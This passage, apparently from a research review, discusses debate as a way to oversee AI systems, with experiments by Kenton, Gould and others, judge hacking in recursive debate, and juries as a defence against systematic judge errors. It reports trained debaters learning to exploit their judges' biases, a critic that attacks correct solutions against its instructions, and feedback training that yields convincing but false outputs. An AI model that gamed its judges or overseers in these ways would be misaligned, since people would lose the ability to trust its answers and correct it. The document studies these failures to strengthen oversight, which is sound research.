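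(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

It matters more that accuracy stayed close to its peak than that the peak was 2 points higher. Developers with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method whose results collapse after the peak is risky even if the peak is high.

The critic, however, had to work under a word limit, because without one it won almost every debate in early trials. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. The right restriction may depend on the judge. Current models differ in how they respond to length, and people could need a looser limit or a different rule.

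The two teams' results are less contradictory than they look. Kenton and colleagues used a more capable judge, a tighter limit on critics and harder problems. Their critic also learned to attack nearly every solution, even when instructed to confirm correct ones. The proposer's accuracy was again fairly robust. With a weakened judge, telling both the proposer and the critic to mislead it made it less reliable but hardly changed the proposer's peak accuracy.

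It is unclear whether the critic needs to learn. Gould and colleagues found that selecting the best arguments for both sides worked no better than selecting only the proposer's and leaving the critic unchanged. But in preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, an unchanging critic did no better than no critic. Selection and training may give different results, or the difference may come from the tasks and models. The question matters for judges because a critic that never learns can't adapt to a judge's faults.

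In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions well, but improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too resistant to persuasion or too inconsistent. None of these experiments can show whether a critic would find people easier or harder to persuade of the truth.

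Debaters could learn to exploit human judges too. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it. They also cite evidence that training on human feedback can produce convincing but false outputs. Debaters would probably find different flaws in human judges than in model judges. Researchers could check for this by having people and the model judge the same debates from several stages of a training run. If the model's verdicts move away from people's as training goes on, the model is no longer a good stand-in for them.

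### Systematic errors and the case for juries

A judge's faults can do even more damage in recursive debate, which *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) describes as debate in which the debaters break a complex problem into simpler ones. In the prime-counting game, for example, Alice and Bob narrow their dispute to a single number. In such debates the judge rules only on a small claim at the end, so one wrong ruling can decide the whole debate.

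Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examine this danger in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. They use "judge hacking" to mean debaters learning to exploit a judge's biases and mistaken beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win.

Random errors are much less dangerous than errors that repeat on the same claims. Suppose a judge has an independent 10% chance of being wrong each time it is asked about a claim. Asking five times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to under 1%. Now suppose a second judge is always wrong about the same 10% of claims and always right about the rest. Asking this judge again doesn't help, and a dishonest debater who can steer the dispute to one of those claims will win every time. Both judges are 90% accurate on randomly chosen claims, so an ordinary accuracy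 test wouldn't reveal the difference.

People have this problem as much as models do. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that both the institute's sketch of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. A model that imitated people perfectly would make the same errors.

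Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a jury could help if its members are diverse, since voting can't remove errors they all share. If each of three judges is consistently wrong about 10% of claims, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong about 2.8%.

Diversity alone doesn't guarantee safety, though, because a debater who can find and reach one of the remaining 2.8% of claims can still win. Voudouris and colleagues therefore care about the worst claim a debater can steer the judge towards, not just the average claim. A jury would have to remove the errors a debater can reach, and making errors rarer overall might not do that.

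They leave open how a jury should use its members' confidence, how diverse it should be, whether members should confer, and whether to mix people with models. UK AISI, the same institute, lists among its research priorities the related question of whether giving more weight to confident human raters would improve training. Doing so could make training worse if people are most confident about the claims they consistently get wrong.

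Carro and colleagues' panels of people and models provide some early evidence on all four questions. But the debaters argued for fixed statements and never trained against a panel, so they had no chance to look for errors its members shared. A stricter test would reward debaters for winning over one jury, then show their debates to a jury of different judges. If the debaters won more often before the first jury, they would have learned something about those particular judges and not just how to argue well.
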